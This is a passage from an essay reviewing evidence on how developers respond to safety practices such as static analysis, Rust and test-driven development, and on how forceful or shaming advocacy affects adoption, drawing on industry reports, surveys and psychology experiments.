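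O'Hearn (2016), an engineering manager who worked on static analysis at Facebook, suggested judging a tool by its fix rate instead of its false positive rate. The fix rate measures what developers do, but a tool could get an excellent one by reporting only trivial mistakes. Infer's checks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it, had a fix rate of about 50%. Developers still valued the checks because data races are very hard to track down by hand. Facebook's News Feed engineers had even asked for the checks before the checks were ready, because they were about to let hundreds of pieces of single-threaded code run in parallel.

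Long lists of warnings can also be useful to security engineers. Another Facebook tool, Zoncolan, searches the website's code for security faults and shows security engineers everything it finds on a dashboard. Over six months, this led them to 122 severe faults in existing code, and Zoncolan caught another 211 during code review. Going through such lists is part of a security engineer's job, whereas other developers have to interrupt their own work to do it.

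### Customers who dismissed true warnings

Google and Facebook could build their tools into software their programmers already used, but Coverity had to persuade other companies to buy its tool. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block et al., 2010) describes trials in which Coverity ran its tool on a potential customer's code and presented the results soon afterwards. Sometimes the tool found a serious memory fault in important code and the customer said, "So?", explaining that the program would crash and someone would call.

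Other customers insisted that true warnings were false. One programmer maintained that C lets a program write one element past the end of an array and, after a heated argument, said they would have to agree to disagree. (C does let a program calculate that address, but not write to it.) Others called a report false because they didn't understand it.

Coverity's staff concluded that arguing "reliably kills sales". They found it better to hold a large meeting, where a respected colleague was more likely to understand the fault or to have suffered from a similar one. This fits the survey by Witschey and colleagues, in which other people's example was important. A large meeting also means correcting someone in front of their colleagues, and Coverity's staff don't say how the people they corrected felt about the tool afterwards.

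When more than about 30% of the warnings from Coverity's static analysis tool were false, people began to ignore it. They then dismissed complicated true warnings as false, which further reduced their trust. Coverity aimed to keep false warnings below 20%, and for years it left out checks for concurrency faults because it couldn't explain the results to many users. Monitors for AI agents could lose users' trust in the same way.

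Status also affected how people reacted to the tool. Because it was expensive, it needed someone inside the customer's company to champion it, and that person often had at least one enemy there who would enjoy a really stupid false alarm. At one company, staff had fixed about 1,200 of roughly 2,400 reported errors when a new, improved version reported 3,600. Their manager was furious, partly because the upgrade seemed to have undone all their work.

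These are a vendor's stories, chosen partly because they are funny, and Coverity had an interest in thinking its customers were wrong. But it also had a strong interest in learning what put them off, and Google's weekly complaints about `%s` show the same confusion at a company that wasn't selling anything to its own programmers.

### Android's new code

Rust demands much more of programmers than an occasional warning does. Google began moving new Android development to memory-safe languages around 2019, but it left most of the old C and C++ alone except for bug fixes. Google explained in 2024 why this makes more difference than one might expect. Most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. If a vulnerability lasts $\lambda$ years on average, the fraction left after $t$ years is

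$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

With an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, which is close to Google's experience, five-year-old code has $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the vulnerabilities it started with. Its vulnerability density is therefore 7.4 times lower than that of new code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software, the density is 3.4 times lower.

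Google did not ask people who maintain large C++ programs to rewrite them in Rust. That would have been the worst of the work, and it would have given those programmers more reason than anyone to resent Rust. The US government's request was harder to meet because it asked for plans to remove memory-safety faults from existing products.

Memory-safety faults fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that their share had dropped below 20% for the first time, and that Google's developers were by then adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the system. Google was also making its old code safer during those years, so the decline isn't all due to new languages. The company thought this work might explain why the results were better than its simulation had predicted. The percentage can also fall if other kinds of vulnerability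 become more common.

Vander Stoep's figures for vulnerability density compare the languages more directly. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. Vander Stoep calls this a reduction of more than 1,000 times, and the ratio between the two figures is about 5,000.

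One fault is very little to base a rate on. But even at the upper limit of a conventional 95% confidence interval, between five and six faults, the Rust code's fault density would be about 900 times lower than that of the C and C++. People have also had much longer to search the C and C++ for faults. If they have found only a tenth of the faults in the Rust code so far, the difference is still 500-fold. The exact multiple is uncertain, but Rust's advantage here is far too large for these problems to explain.

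The same figures help with the dispute over unsafe code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, they would contain about 200, and Google has found one. Any critics who think unsafe code cancels out most of Rust's benefit are therefore wrong. Google's programmers give unsafe code extra scrutiny, though, so a careless team might do worse.

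There isn't a comparable breakdown for 2026 yet. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) gives an alarming total for a single month, but a total can't show whether Rust is working because it depends heavily on how hard people search for vulnerabilities, and AI has made searching much easier. To update Vander Stoep's figures, Google would have to publish how many of the vulnerabilities concerned memory safety and how many of those were in Rust code.

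### Does Rust save work as well?

Vander Stoep also reported that Rust made development faster. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. If this holds generally, the extra effort associated with Rust is mostly in learning it and connecting it to old code, and programmers recover some of that effort later.

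The comparison covered only Android's own developers, many of whom work in both languages, so better programmers probably don't fully explain Rust's advantage. But nobody assigned the languages at random. Teams that chose Rust may have been more enthusiastic or had components that suited it. The Rust code is also newer than the C++ code, and a ten-line change to an old component can break many things that depend on it, whatever its language.

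The age of the code affects the two results in opposite ways. New code normally contains more vulnerabilities, which makes Rust's low vulnerability density more impressive. But new code is also easier to change, so the figures for undone changes and review time probably make Rust look better than it is. Google published these figures as ratios, without the underlying rates, and Vander Stoep was defending a policy that Android's security team had promoted for years. A fairer test would compare the same programmers working on equally new components in both languages.

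Google's engineers said in a 2022 survey that Rust code was easier to review and more likely to be correct, which agrees with the later records. But the records don't show how Android's C++ programmers felt about the change. Those who disliked Rust could often keep working on the old code, and their objections wouldn't appear in any count of rolled-back changes.

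## What developers say in surveys and interviews

Google's records show how much Rust its Android developers wrote, but not what its C++ programmers thought of the change. Several groups of researchers have asked developers why they use or avoid safety practices, and the answers are mostly about cost and whether the practice suits their work. But nearly all of these researchers wanted to explain why people don't use a practice rather than why they resent it, and hardly any asked how others had promoted it.

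### Approving of a tool and avoiding it

For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen worked at a large company, and four were graduate students who had worked in industry. The researchers asked the developers about their first experience with static analysis and whether they had ever consciously avoided it. They then watched most of the developers work through a tool's warnings and invited all of them to design something better.

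All 20 developers interviewed thought static analysis was worth using, but 19 complained that they couldn't understand the results well enough to tell what was wrong or what to do about it. One learned from his tool that a certain way of signalling an error was bad, but not why or what to do instead. Others described long lists of warnings, settings they couldn't find, and tools that made them leave their code editor. "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it," one said. This is consistent with Facebook's records, in which developers ignored warnings that arrived overnight and fixed most of those that arrived during code review.

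Later surveys found much the same, according to a 2025 review by Umann and Porkoláb, *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* In one, 375 developers at Microsoft ranked what made these tools difficult to use. Having the wrong checks switched on by default came first, followed by bad warning messages and then false alarms. Missing too many faults came almost last. Developers who use security analysers may feel differently. In a 2024 survey of 175 of them, those who changed the settings switched checks on more often than off, so they seemed willing to put up with some extra warnings.

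All the developers Johnson and colleagues interviewed had tried static analysis. Developers who had refused to try it might have given quite different reasons.

### Why companies hesitated over Rust

People argue about Rust much more heatedly than about static analysis, so backlash should be easier to find in a study of Rust. For *Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language* (2021), Fulton, Chan and colleagues interviewed 16 mostly senior developers who had used Rust on their teams or tried to introduce it, then surveyed 178 people through Rust forums and chat channels.

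Nine of the 16 interviewees and 41% of the survey respondents had met pushback from teammates or managers. The most common worries were that Rust was unfamiliar and hard to learn. Some employers also doubted they could hire Rust programmers, or didn't want another language in the company. One interviewee said that managers with a large, mature C++ system were much more sceptical of Rust, "maybe not on its merits" but because they would have to connect it to everything they already had.

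The respondents' experience suggests these worries were reasonable. Most (59%) had found Rust harder to learn than other languages, and one interviewee needed about three months to feel fully comfortable in it. Among those who had moved code to Rust from Python, 70% found this easy, compared with 54% for C and 52% for C++. C and C++ programs had more safety to gain from the move, because Python is already memory-safe, but fewer people found them easy to move.

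Most respondents (89%) said that once their Rust code compiled, they spent less time debugging it than code in another language they knew well. A manager deciding whether to allow Rust has to accept drawbacks that are certain and immediate in exchange for a later benefit that only people who already use Rust can vouch for.

Most of those people favored Rust. Fulton and colleagues found their first interviewees through a longtime member of the core Rust team, and many of the 16 were promoting Rust at their companies. Only one had failed to get it adopted. About 12 survey respondents (7%) no longer used Rust, but all except one of the 178 said they would probably or definitely use it again, so the sample included at most one person who had turned against the language. The researchers warned that they might have missed drawbacks that drive people away entirely.

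### Advice to advocates

Fulton and colleagues also asked for advice on getting Rust adopted. Seventeen interviewees and survey respondents recommended starting small. Others suggested building a prototype that the team could throw away if it failed, admitting the drawbacks, and giving people time to learn. Several said advocates should know Rust well and be ready to teach it, and one advised them to "mentor aggressively for a long time". Eight recommended patience and four recommended persistence, which can conflict when a manager has already said no.

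One respondent wrote that being "friendly, helpful, and humble" usually worked better than being "pushy, righteous, and evangelical". The same person told advocates to become experts and share their knowledge generously. A friendly expert saves colleagues a lot of work, so if this advice works, much of the effect may come from the help rather than the tone.

People who promote security for a living gave similar advice. Haney and Lutters (2018), in *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, interviewed 28 of them from industry, government, universities and non-profits. The title comes from an interviewee's summary of how audiences see security. The advocates said they first had to earn trust, partly by being honest about risks. They then tried to explain the subject plainly, make it interesting, and recommend practical steps.

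Haney (2019) quoted some security advocates in slides. One wanted to give advice that "is not preaching" and that let people know they weren't stupid. Adam Shostack reached a similar conclusion at Microsoft after security staff had made engineers feel stupid about threat modelling. Another interviewee called security "a fear-mongering industry", and a third said that people in the field did many things only because they had heard it was right, without knowing why.

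This study questioned 28 advocates but not their audiences. The advocates were describing what made people like themselves successful, and most had been in security for over ten years, so the researchers probably heard little from people who had tried this work and given up. Even so, one advocate admitted to manipulating people and saw nothing wrong with it if it was for their own good, though people who noticed the manipulation might disagree.

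### How often people blamed the advocate

The table lists the advocate's manner alongside the other reasons developers gave. The figures for static analysis are numbers of developers out of 20. The figures for Rust are percentages of survey respondents, and must refer only to people who had met reluctance or a refusal at work, because the researchers asked only them for reasons.

| Reason | Static analysis (Johnson and colleagues) | Rust (Fulton and colleagues) |
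|---|---|---|
| Hard to understand or learn | 19 | 50% |
| Hard to adjust to one's needs | 17 | not on the list |
| Poor fit with existing work or code | 15 | 27% |
| False alarms and badly presented warnings | 14 | not on the list |
| Unfamiliar | no category | 69% |
| Unwillingness to add another language | no category | 46% |
| Difficulty of hiring | no category | 42% |
| Pressure to deliver a product | no category | 38% |
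| The advocate's manner | no category | not on the list |

Fulton and colleagues gave respondents 13 reasons to choose from and a box for adding others. None of the 13 was about the advocate. Only two of the remarks they quote criticise how people promote Rust. One is the advice against being pushy. In the other, a respondent complained that Rust takes months to learn and mocked advocates "prepared to sacrifice their first born" for the idea that it is the future.

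Developers hardly mention how advocates promote a practice, but the researchers gave them little opportunity to do so. The interviews on static analysis are slightly better evidence than the survey because the questions were open-ended. A developer who had avoided a tool because a colleague kept nagging could have said so, but Johnson and colleagues report no such case. However, few people nag each other about static analysis, so backlash is unlikely to appear there.

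The Rust results are limited because the respondents were mostly reporting other people's objections, often those of colleagues they had been trying to persuade. A colleague who finds an advocate tiresome can truthfully and politely say instead that Rust is hard to learn. Markus noticed the same thing in the accounting dispute, where complaints about ease of use masked deeper grievances.

Critics are less polite on internet forums, and Fulton and colleagues mention an earlier study of posts about Rust on Reddit and Hacker News. That study proposed three barriers to adoption, all technical, such as the difficulty of fitting Rust into an existing system. This makes it a little less likely that the advocates' manner is the main reason people don't adopt Rust. It doesn't show how many people resent the advocates, because someone can resent them and also have a technical reason. To find out, researchers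 would need to question an advocate's colleagues separately and anonymously, and include the advocate's manner in the list of possible reasons.

### Colleagues, managers and required methods

Witschey and colleagues looked at developers' surroundings as well as their opinions, and found that having seen others use security tools was the best predictor of using them. The odds ratio was 4.46 for each step up the agreement scale. As a hypothetical example, if 20% of developers who disagreed that they had seen this used the tools themselves, the figure would be about 53% among those one step up, who neither agreed nor disagreed.

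Two of the other statements they tested relate to shaming. Agreeing that people who use security tools have more prestige had an odds ratio of 3.16, which in the same example would raise 20% to about 44%. Agreeing that "if the software I develop were insecure I would be embarrassed" had a ratio of 1.68, which would raise it to about 30%. Adoption was therefore more strongly associated with seeing tool users as prestigious than with expecting to be embarrassed by insecure software. But people can feel embarrassed without being shamed, and none of the statements was about being shamed.

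The exact ratios are uncertain because of how the researchers assembled their sample. Few of the developers they first recruited through companies used security tools, so they added people from mailing lists for users of such tools. As a result, 130 of the 132 people who never used the tools came from companies, while about three quarters of the frequent users came from the mailing lists. People on a tool's mailing list have probably seen others use it, so combining the two groups may have exaggerated the link, though it also held among the company developers alone.

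The researchers also had to discard 313 responses from the mailing lists, where they were offering gift cards, because people had finished in under five minutes, and they kept 61. Other researchers had similar trouble in the 2024 survey of security analysers, where 260 of the 1,263 people screened claimed to have used tools that didn't exist.

Developers whose superiors expected them to use security tools were much more likely to count as users. But Witschey and colleagues counted people as frequent users if a tool automatically analysed the code they submitted, even if they ignored every warning, so some of this adoption could be token compliance.

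The same group had earlier interviewed 42 professional developers, and everyone whose company required security tools said they used them. The researchers contrasted this with hospitals, where staff often get round rules about scanning barcodes on patients and drugs. They suggested that developers comply because they think the tools help them. Convenience may also explain it, since letting a tool run in the background is much less trouble than scanning every patient.

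A required way of working is harder to follow without effort. *Explaining software developer acceptance of methodologies* (Riemenschneider, Hardgrave and Davis, 2002) studied a large company that had let its developers work as they liked but was now imposing a single development method. According to the University of Arkansas' *Resistance Is Futile*, the company presented the method, trained people for six weeks and then told them in writing to start using it. Six weeks later, 128 developers answered a questionnaire about whether they intended to use it.

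The researchers compared five psychological models of why people accept new technology, and none included all the most important factors. Usefulness mattered most, and the other factors were compatibility with existing habits, complexity, social pressure and orders from the company. Bill Hardgrave, one of the researchers, said that "positive consequences for the organization cannot offset negative consequences for the individual." He explained that a method might help the company in the long run but slow down individual developers, who would lose out if their pay depended on their own output.

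This suggests that an order can influence people without making up for a method they find useless. But the developers were stating intentions at a company that had just told them what to do. They had all received the same instruction, so the researchers couldn't compare them with developers who were free to choose.

### Newcomers and established kernel developers

If developers resist Rust because it threatens their status, newcomers can be expected to welcome it and experts in C to oppose it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence from the Linux kernel in *An Empirical Study of Rust-for-Linux*, though they used development records, not a survey. They collected 1,540 code changes and thousands of emails and chat messages, and grouped developers by the time since their first contribution to Linux.

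About six in ten of the Rust developers had been contributing for less than two years, a clearly higher share than in the three other parts of the kernel the researchers examined. Twenty-nine of these newcomers had never submitted a line of C, though a newcomer to Linux may be a very experienced programmer. The newcomers worked mostly on Rust's own tools and libraries and took little part in developing the rest of the kernel.

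Five of the six Rust drivers in the study were written mainly by established Linux developers, so this divide fits the status explanation less well than it first appears to. Expertise in C evidently didn't stop these developers from trying Rust. Christoph Hellwig, who fought hardest against a second language in the kernel, had also written a fair amount of Rust.

Li and colleagues also found that review delays for proposed Rust changes averaged 280 hours in the first half of 2023, about 200 times as long as three years earlier. Few reviewers knew both Rust and the kernel, and the Rust developers preferred an online chat forum to the kernel's traditional mailing lists. Some maintainers didn't want to review the Rust wrappers until they had seen real drivers that needed them, but the Rust developers couldn't write those drivers without the wrappers. Any of this could make a newcomer feel unwelcome,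 but the delays alone don't show that maintainers resented Rust, because maintainers who can't read it would cause them too.

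## Controlled experiments on the practices and on forceful persuasion

Some experiments have tested whether safety practices work as well as their promoters said. If the promoters exaggerated, people have a good reason to be annoyed. Other experiments have tested whether forceful persuasion makes people resist, but hardly any of these involved programmers.

### Writing the tests first

In *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005) isolated the most distinctive part of TDD, writing tests before code. They randomly assigned 35 students in Turin to two groups balanced for skill. Both groups worked on one small feature at a time, but one wrote the tests before the code and the other wrote them after. The students wrote a program to keep score in bowling, an exercise that came from Robert Martin, and the researchers checked their programs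 with 105 hidden tests.

Eleven students dropped out or never handed in a final version, which left 24. Those who wrote tests first wrote 52% more tests per hour on average, but their programs were no better. They also finished 28% more features per hour, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

The researchers still concluded that writing tests first appeared to improve productivity, because students who wrote more tests per hour also finished more features per hour. This argument is weak because differences in students' speed would produce the correlation even if the tests did nothing for them. If two students write identical programs with identical tests and one takes half as long, that student scores twice as high on both measures.

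Some promoters were quick to use the study. Haacked's *Research Supports The Effectiveness of TDD* (2008) presented it as support for "the many claims I've made on my blog". Shore was more careful about the research in general. His *AoA Correction* publicly corrected a passage in his book on agile development that relied on an article's summary of industry studies. He had noticed before the book went to print that the academic results were inconsistent, but forgot to fix the passage.

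### Why the industrial results looked better

The most impressive figures for TDD come from a 2008 study by Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues of one team at IBM and three at Microsoft. According to InfoQ's *Empirical Studies Show Test Driven Development Improves Quality* (2009), the researchers compared each team with another that worked on the same product, under the same higher-level manager, without TDD. None of the teams knew at the time that they would be studied.

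The TDD teams had fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release: 39% fewer for IBM, 62% for Windows, 76% for MSN and 91% for Visual Studio, calculated from the figures Kelly reproduces in *Study on benefits of TDD*. Managers guessed that TDD had added 15% to 35% to the initial development time, though the teams thought easier maintenance made up for it.

The teams were professionals building real products, which is a big advantage over experiments that used students or bowling-score exercises. But nobody assigned the teams to TDD at random, and a team that takes up a demanding method may be unusually keen or have an unusually good leader. The two teams in each pair also wrote different code. The study therefore shows that good teams can do very well with TDD, but not how well they would have done without it.

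*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 experiments with 411 participants, all new to TDD, at eight universities and four companies. The experiments compared TDD with working in equally short cycles but writing each test after the code. The researchers ran their own tests on each program and measured the percentage it passed.

Programs written with TDD scored about 7 points lower on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14 points lower to slightly above zero, so TDD may have made these beginners' programs somewhat worse or made no difference. A large immediate benefit is very unlikely. Results varied a lot between experiments, from 29 points lower at one university to 17 points higher at a company with very few participants.

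Part of the conflict with the industrial results probably comes from what each study compared TDD with. Of the 36 earlier studies that Santos and colleagues listed, only five compared it with short cycles in which the tests came after the code. Most compared it with leaving all the testing to the end. According to Erdogmus and colleagues, most of the people who were supposed to test at the end in one well-known experiment with professionals didn't do so. If TDD does better than a group that hardly tests, that is evidence that testing helps, but it doesn't show that writing the tests first does.

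The one good reply from defenders of TDD is that it takes months to learn. The industrial studies usually lasted months or years, while the experiments lasted days or weeks. Santos and colleagues agreed that this might matter and called for experiments with experts.

They also found that quality dropped more for professionals than for students, and suggested that professionals might be more resistant to change. But the professionals had signed up for an optional course on the subject. A simpler explanation is that their quality had further to fall, since it was higher than the students' when they wrote the tests afterwards.

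### Small steps

Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016), in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*, tried to find out which part of TDD helps. During week-long workshops at two companies, they recorded 39 professionals' work in their code editors, 82 tasks in all. For each task they calculated the typical length of a cycle in minutes ($G$), how much that length varied ($U$), the percentage of cycles spent on refactoring ($R$), and how often the test came first. The formula that best predicted the quality of the program, on a scale from 0 to 100, was

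$$Q = 77.7 - 0.34G - 0.43U - 0.25R$$

Working in cycles of 5 minutes instead of 15 was therefore associated with a score 3.4 points higher. Test order isn't in the formula because it didn't help predict quality. The negative effect of refactoring is odd, and the researchers suspected that people were adding new, untested code while refactoring.

The formula accounts for only about 12% of the variation in quality. Fucci and colleagues called the study observational, since they couldn't assign anyone to a cycle length. Programmers may work in small, steady steps because they are already skilled. The participants wrote the test first in only about a third of their cycles on average, so we can't learn much from the study about people who nearly always do.

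Martin demanded both short cycles and writing tests first. He and others treated writing tests first as a mark of professionalism, but the evidence for it is weaker than the modest evidence for short cycles. No evidence supported his half-joking claim that TDD always saves time. *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on AI coding agents, still exaggerates, though more mildly. It states that researchers have repeatedly found that TDD significantly improves quality, and it relies on the studies of IBM and Microsoft teams and the experiment in which the comparison group mostly stopped testing.

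### What programmers do in their editors

Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*, recorded what programmers did instead of asking them. Add-ons in the code editors of 2,443 developers logged when they read, wrote and ran tests over two and a half years. Only 43 developers (1.7%) ever met a strict definition of TDD, and 136 (5.6%) met a looser one. Even the most devoted user didn't follow TDD in most sessions.

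Developers had said they used TDD in 574 of the projects, but the recordings confirmed it in only 47. That is 8%, although the same paper later gives 12%. Developers also thought they spent about half their time on tests, but they spent about a quarter.

The add-ons couldn't detect tests run outside the editor, so the real figures are probably higher. But many of these developers had chosen to install a tool that reports on testing, so they probably test more than average. The gap between the testing they reported and the testing the add-ons recorded is also far too wide for missing data to explain easily.

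Hansson has admitted that he publicly endorsed TDD out of shame when he wasn't following it, and some of these developers may have done the same. Others may have believed that writing an occasional test first was TDD. Beller and colleagues suggested several reasons why so few people practised it, including time pressure and the lack of clear evidence that it works, but they didn't ask anyone about shame.

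### Tests written by AI

Researchers have recently run similar comparisons on AI models, which avoids the problem of participants dropping out or resenting the instructions. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs and kept those whose faults were fairly hard to find. Tests that the models wrote before any code caught 25% of the faults. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%, because the models tended to copy the code's mistakes into the tests. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help.

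This is better evidence for writing tests first than any of the experiments on people, though it supports a narrower claim, that doing so keeps the tests more independent of the code. Tests written first still missed three quarters of the faults. The models were mostly small and cheap, so the best current models may do better in either order.

The results for finished programs are mixed. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), three models solved more programming problems when prompted to think of tests first than with any of four other prompting methods. But *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) found that TDD didn't reliably help one model, Qwen3.5, when it also had to interpret the test results. It misjudged them and tried to repair things that weren't broken.

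### What Rust costs a beginner

The main complaint about Rust is that it is hard to learn. Coblenz, Mazurek and Hicks (2022), in *Garbage Collection Makes Rust Easier to Use*, measured part of that difficulty in a university course with 633 students. They had built an optional garbage collector for Rust, called Bronze, which lets programmers ignore some of the rules about who may change a piece of data. They randomly assigned 190 student volunteers to Bronze and 195 to ordinary Rust.

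The hardest task was to simulate turtles living on a campus. The campus kept a list of all the turtles, and each turtle kept a list of its children, so the same turtle appeared in two lists and code using either list might need to change it. Rust normally forbids this kind of sharing. These two functions, simplified from the style of the assignment, both rename a turtle:

```rust
// Ordinary Rust
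fn rename(t: &Rc<RefCell<Turtle>>, name: String) {
    t.borrow_mut().name = name;
}

// With Bronze
fn rename_gc(mut t: GcRef<Turtle>, name: String) {
    t.name = name;
}
```

In ordinary Rust, the student has to put each turtle inside two containers. `Rc` counts how many places are using the turtle, and `RefCell` checks, while the program runs, that only one of them is changing it at a time. With Bronze, the student needs only one container and doesn't have to request access to the turtle before changing it.

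Students with Bronze were more likely to complete this task, and those who finished took a median of 4 hours, compared with 12 for ordinary Rust. This set of rules therefore added about a working day to one assignment for a beginner. The students with Bronze then had to repeat the task without it, which took a median of 8 hours, so they saved no time overall.

The comparison has some problems. Students reported their own hours. The researchers also had to leave out 51 of the 190 Bronze students but only 1 of the 195 others, mostly because they had withdrawn. If the weaker students left, the Bronze group would look better than it should. Coblenz and colleagues thought the difference in hours was too large for this to explain, and they are probably right. They later found that their first version of Bronze could break one of Rust's guarantees, so part of its convenience came from a missing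 check. They fixed it, and most of the student programs they tried needed only small changes.

The two groups liked Rust about equally at the end. Everyone had done the hard version by then, so this doesn't show that difficulty has no effect on liking. Students who reported more stress and frustration tended to like Rust less, and the link between unexpected extra time and liking was weaker. If this holds for professionals, an unpredictable practice may annoy them more than a merely slow one.

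### Reactance

None of these experiments varied how anyone promoted the practice. Psychologists have done that for other kinds of advice. Jack Brehm introduced the idea of reactance in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). He proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened may do the forbidden thing, start to value it more, or turn against whoever made the threat. The reaction should be stronger when the freedom matters more, which may be why an order about how to write code annoys programmers more than an order about which expense form to use.

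For decades researchers mostly inferred reactance from its effects. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen measured it more directly in *On the Nature of Reactance and Its Role in Persuasive Health Communication* (2005). They gave students messages that recommended flossing or drinking less alcohol. Some messages suggested the behaviour, and others told readers they simply had to do it. The students then rated how far the message had tried to pressure them or decide for them, and how irritated, angry, annoyed or aggravated they felt. They also wrote down their thoughts, and coders counted those that argued against the message.

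Students found the forceful wording more threatening, and those who felt threatened were angrier and argued back more. Anger and arguing back were so closely linked that a model treating them as a single reaction fitted the data best. Students who reacted this way had worse attitudes towards the advice and less intention to follow it. Stephen Rains found the same pattern in a 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies with nearly 5,000 participants.

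Dillard and Shen randomised the wording, but not how angry participants became. Someone who already disliked flossing could have been angrier for that reason, so attitude may have partly caused the anger. The study also didn't check whether anyone flossed.

### Disparaging the do-gooder

Some advocates annoy people without telling them what to do. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters what words came to mind about vegetarians, and 47% gave negative ones. Those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more negative words.

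In their other study, some participants rated vegetarians before imagining how vegetarians would judge the morality of meat eaters, and others rated them after. The second group gave lower ratings. No vegetarian had said anything to them, so expecting criticism was enough to lower the ratings. This could help explain why so many programmers complain about Rust zealots but have trouble naming one. A C programmer who reads that responsible people use memory-safe languages can infer that C programmers are considered irresponsible.

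In an earlier set of experiments by Monin and colleagues, *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), people who had just gone along with a morally doubtful task disliked someone who refused to do it, but people who hadn't done the task admired the refuser. Writing about their own good qualities beforehand made the first group less hostile. By analogy, programmers with years of C experience should resent Rust's promoters more than students do, and advocates might meet less hostility if they started with what the old code did well. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on programmers.

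### Extreme protest and moderate allies

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied more aggressive advocacy in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, people read about or watched protesters for causes such as animal rights. Some protesters behaved moderately, while others blocked roads or damaged property. Participants consistently supported a movement less when its protesters were extreme, mainly because they felt they had less in common with them. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. This happened largely regardless of their earlier views.

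Two of the same researchers later found that radical tactics can also have a benefit. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg gave 2,772 people descriptions of a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. Support for the moderate group rose when the second group used radical tactics. The description of the moderates was the same in every case, but they looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

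The two papers don't contradict each other, because one is about the group that behaved badly and its cause, and the other is about calmer groups in the same movement. Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, though a survey like this can't rule out other causes.

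Hector Martin may have done something similar for the other Rust developers, who asked him throughout the dispute to calm down. This would be hard to show, however, because kernel developers had known most of these people for years and could judge them by their code, whereas participants in the experiments knew only what they had just read.

### Correcting people's facts

The popular belief that arguing with people only makes them more certain comes in large part from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In that study, some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction, which became known as the backfire effect.

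The backfire effect has not held up well. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing issues on which people were likely to resist correction. On average, people moved towards the facts, and the researchers found no correction that reliably made beliefs less accurate. Nyhan and Reifler then joined Wood and Porter to study corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but hardly changed how they felt about him.

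An advocate therefore has little reason to withhold a good fault report for fear of making someone cling to bad code. But these experiments used neutral corrections from a news article or a researcher, so they don't show that a correction works equally well when it comes with an insult, or when the person has to admit the mistake in front of colleagues.

### Disliking the advocate and doing it anyway

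Most of this research measures what people think of the advocate or say about the cause, and very little measures what they do. The three can differ. Torvalds said Hector Martin's public shaming made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach, but two weeks later he ruled in favour of the same code.

The few experiments that recorded behaviour had mixed results. For *American Graffiti* (1976), James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders put up signs in university toilets, some sternly forbidding writing on the walls and others asking politely. The stern signs attracted more graffiti, especially when they carried the name of someone with authority. This is reactance, but people could defy the signs without consequences when nobody was watching.

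Shaming worked much better in an American election. For *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008), Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent letters to tens of thousands of Michigan households. In the harshest letter, they listed whether the recipients and their neighbours had voted in the past and promised to send an updated list after the election. Turnout was 37.8% among people who got this letter and 29.7% among those who got none. A letter that only appealed to civic duty raised turnout by less than two percentage points.

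Many recipients probably hated the harsh letter, but they voted. Voting is one short task, and anyone could look up whether they had done it. TDD is more like the toilet wall, because it is hard to check whether someone wrote the tests first. Shame seems more likely to make people do the work when others can check it, and to make them pretend when others can't. Two experiments on such different subjects are weak evidence for this, but it fits what happened to tests and test order.

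### How far this is from working engineers

These participants were mostly students or people recruited online, and many spent only a few minutes on a message about teeth, meat or politics. They didn't have to work with the advocate afterwards. A programmer usually knows much more about the practice than these people knew about the protesters, which should make tone matter less. But programmers also hear from the same advocates for years, so a small irritation could build up. The experiments show that forceful advocacy can cause resentment, but not how much of the resentment among engineers it causes.

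A few studies come closer. In *Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion* (2022), Sanuri Gunawardena and colleagues asked 93 software practitioners to imagine receiving either constructive or destructive comments on their code. Women in particular said destructive comments would make them less motivated to keep working with the reviewer. But the participants were only predicting their reactions, and the study was about criticism in general, not a request to adopt something.

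In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Peter Gorski and colleagues had 53 participants write code with a cryptography library, and some got a warning with advice when they used it insecurely. Of those who got the warning, 73% fixed the problem. The study compared a helpful warning with no warning, so it shows that good advice at the right moment works, but not whether a rude warning would have worked as well. No published experiment appears to have varied the tone of a request to adopt a safety practice and then checked whether programmers adopted it.

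### The missing experiment

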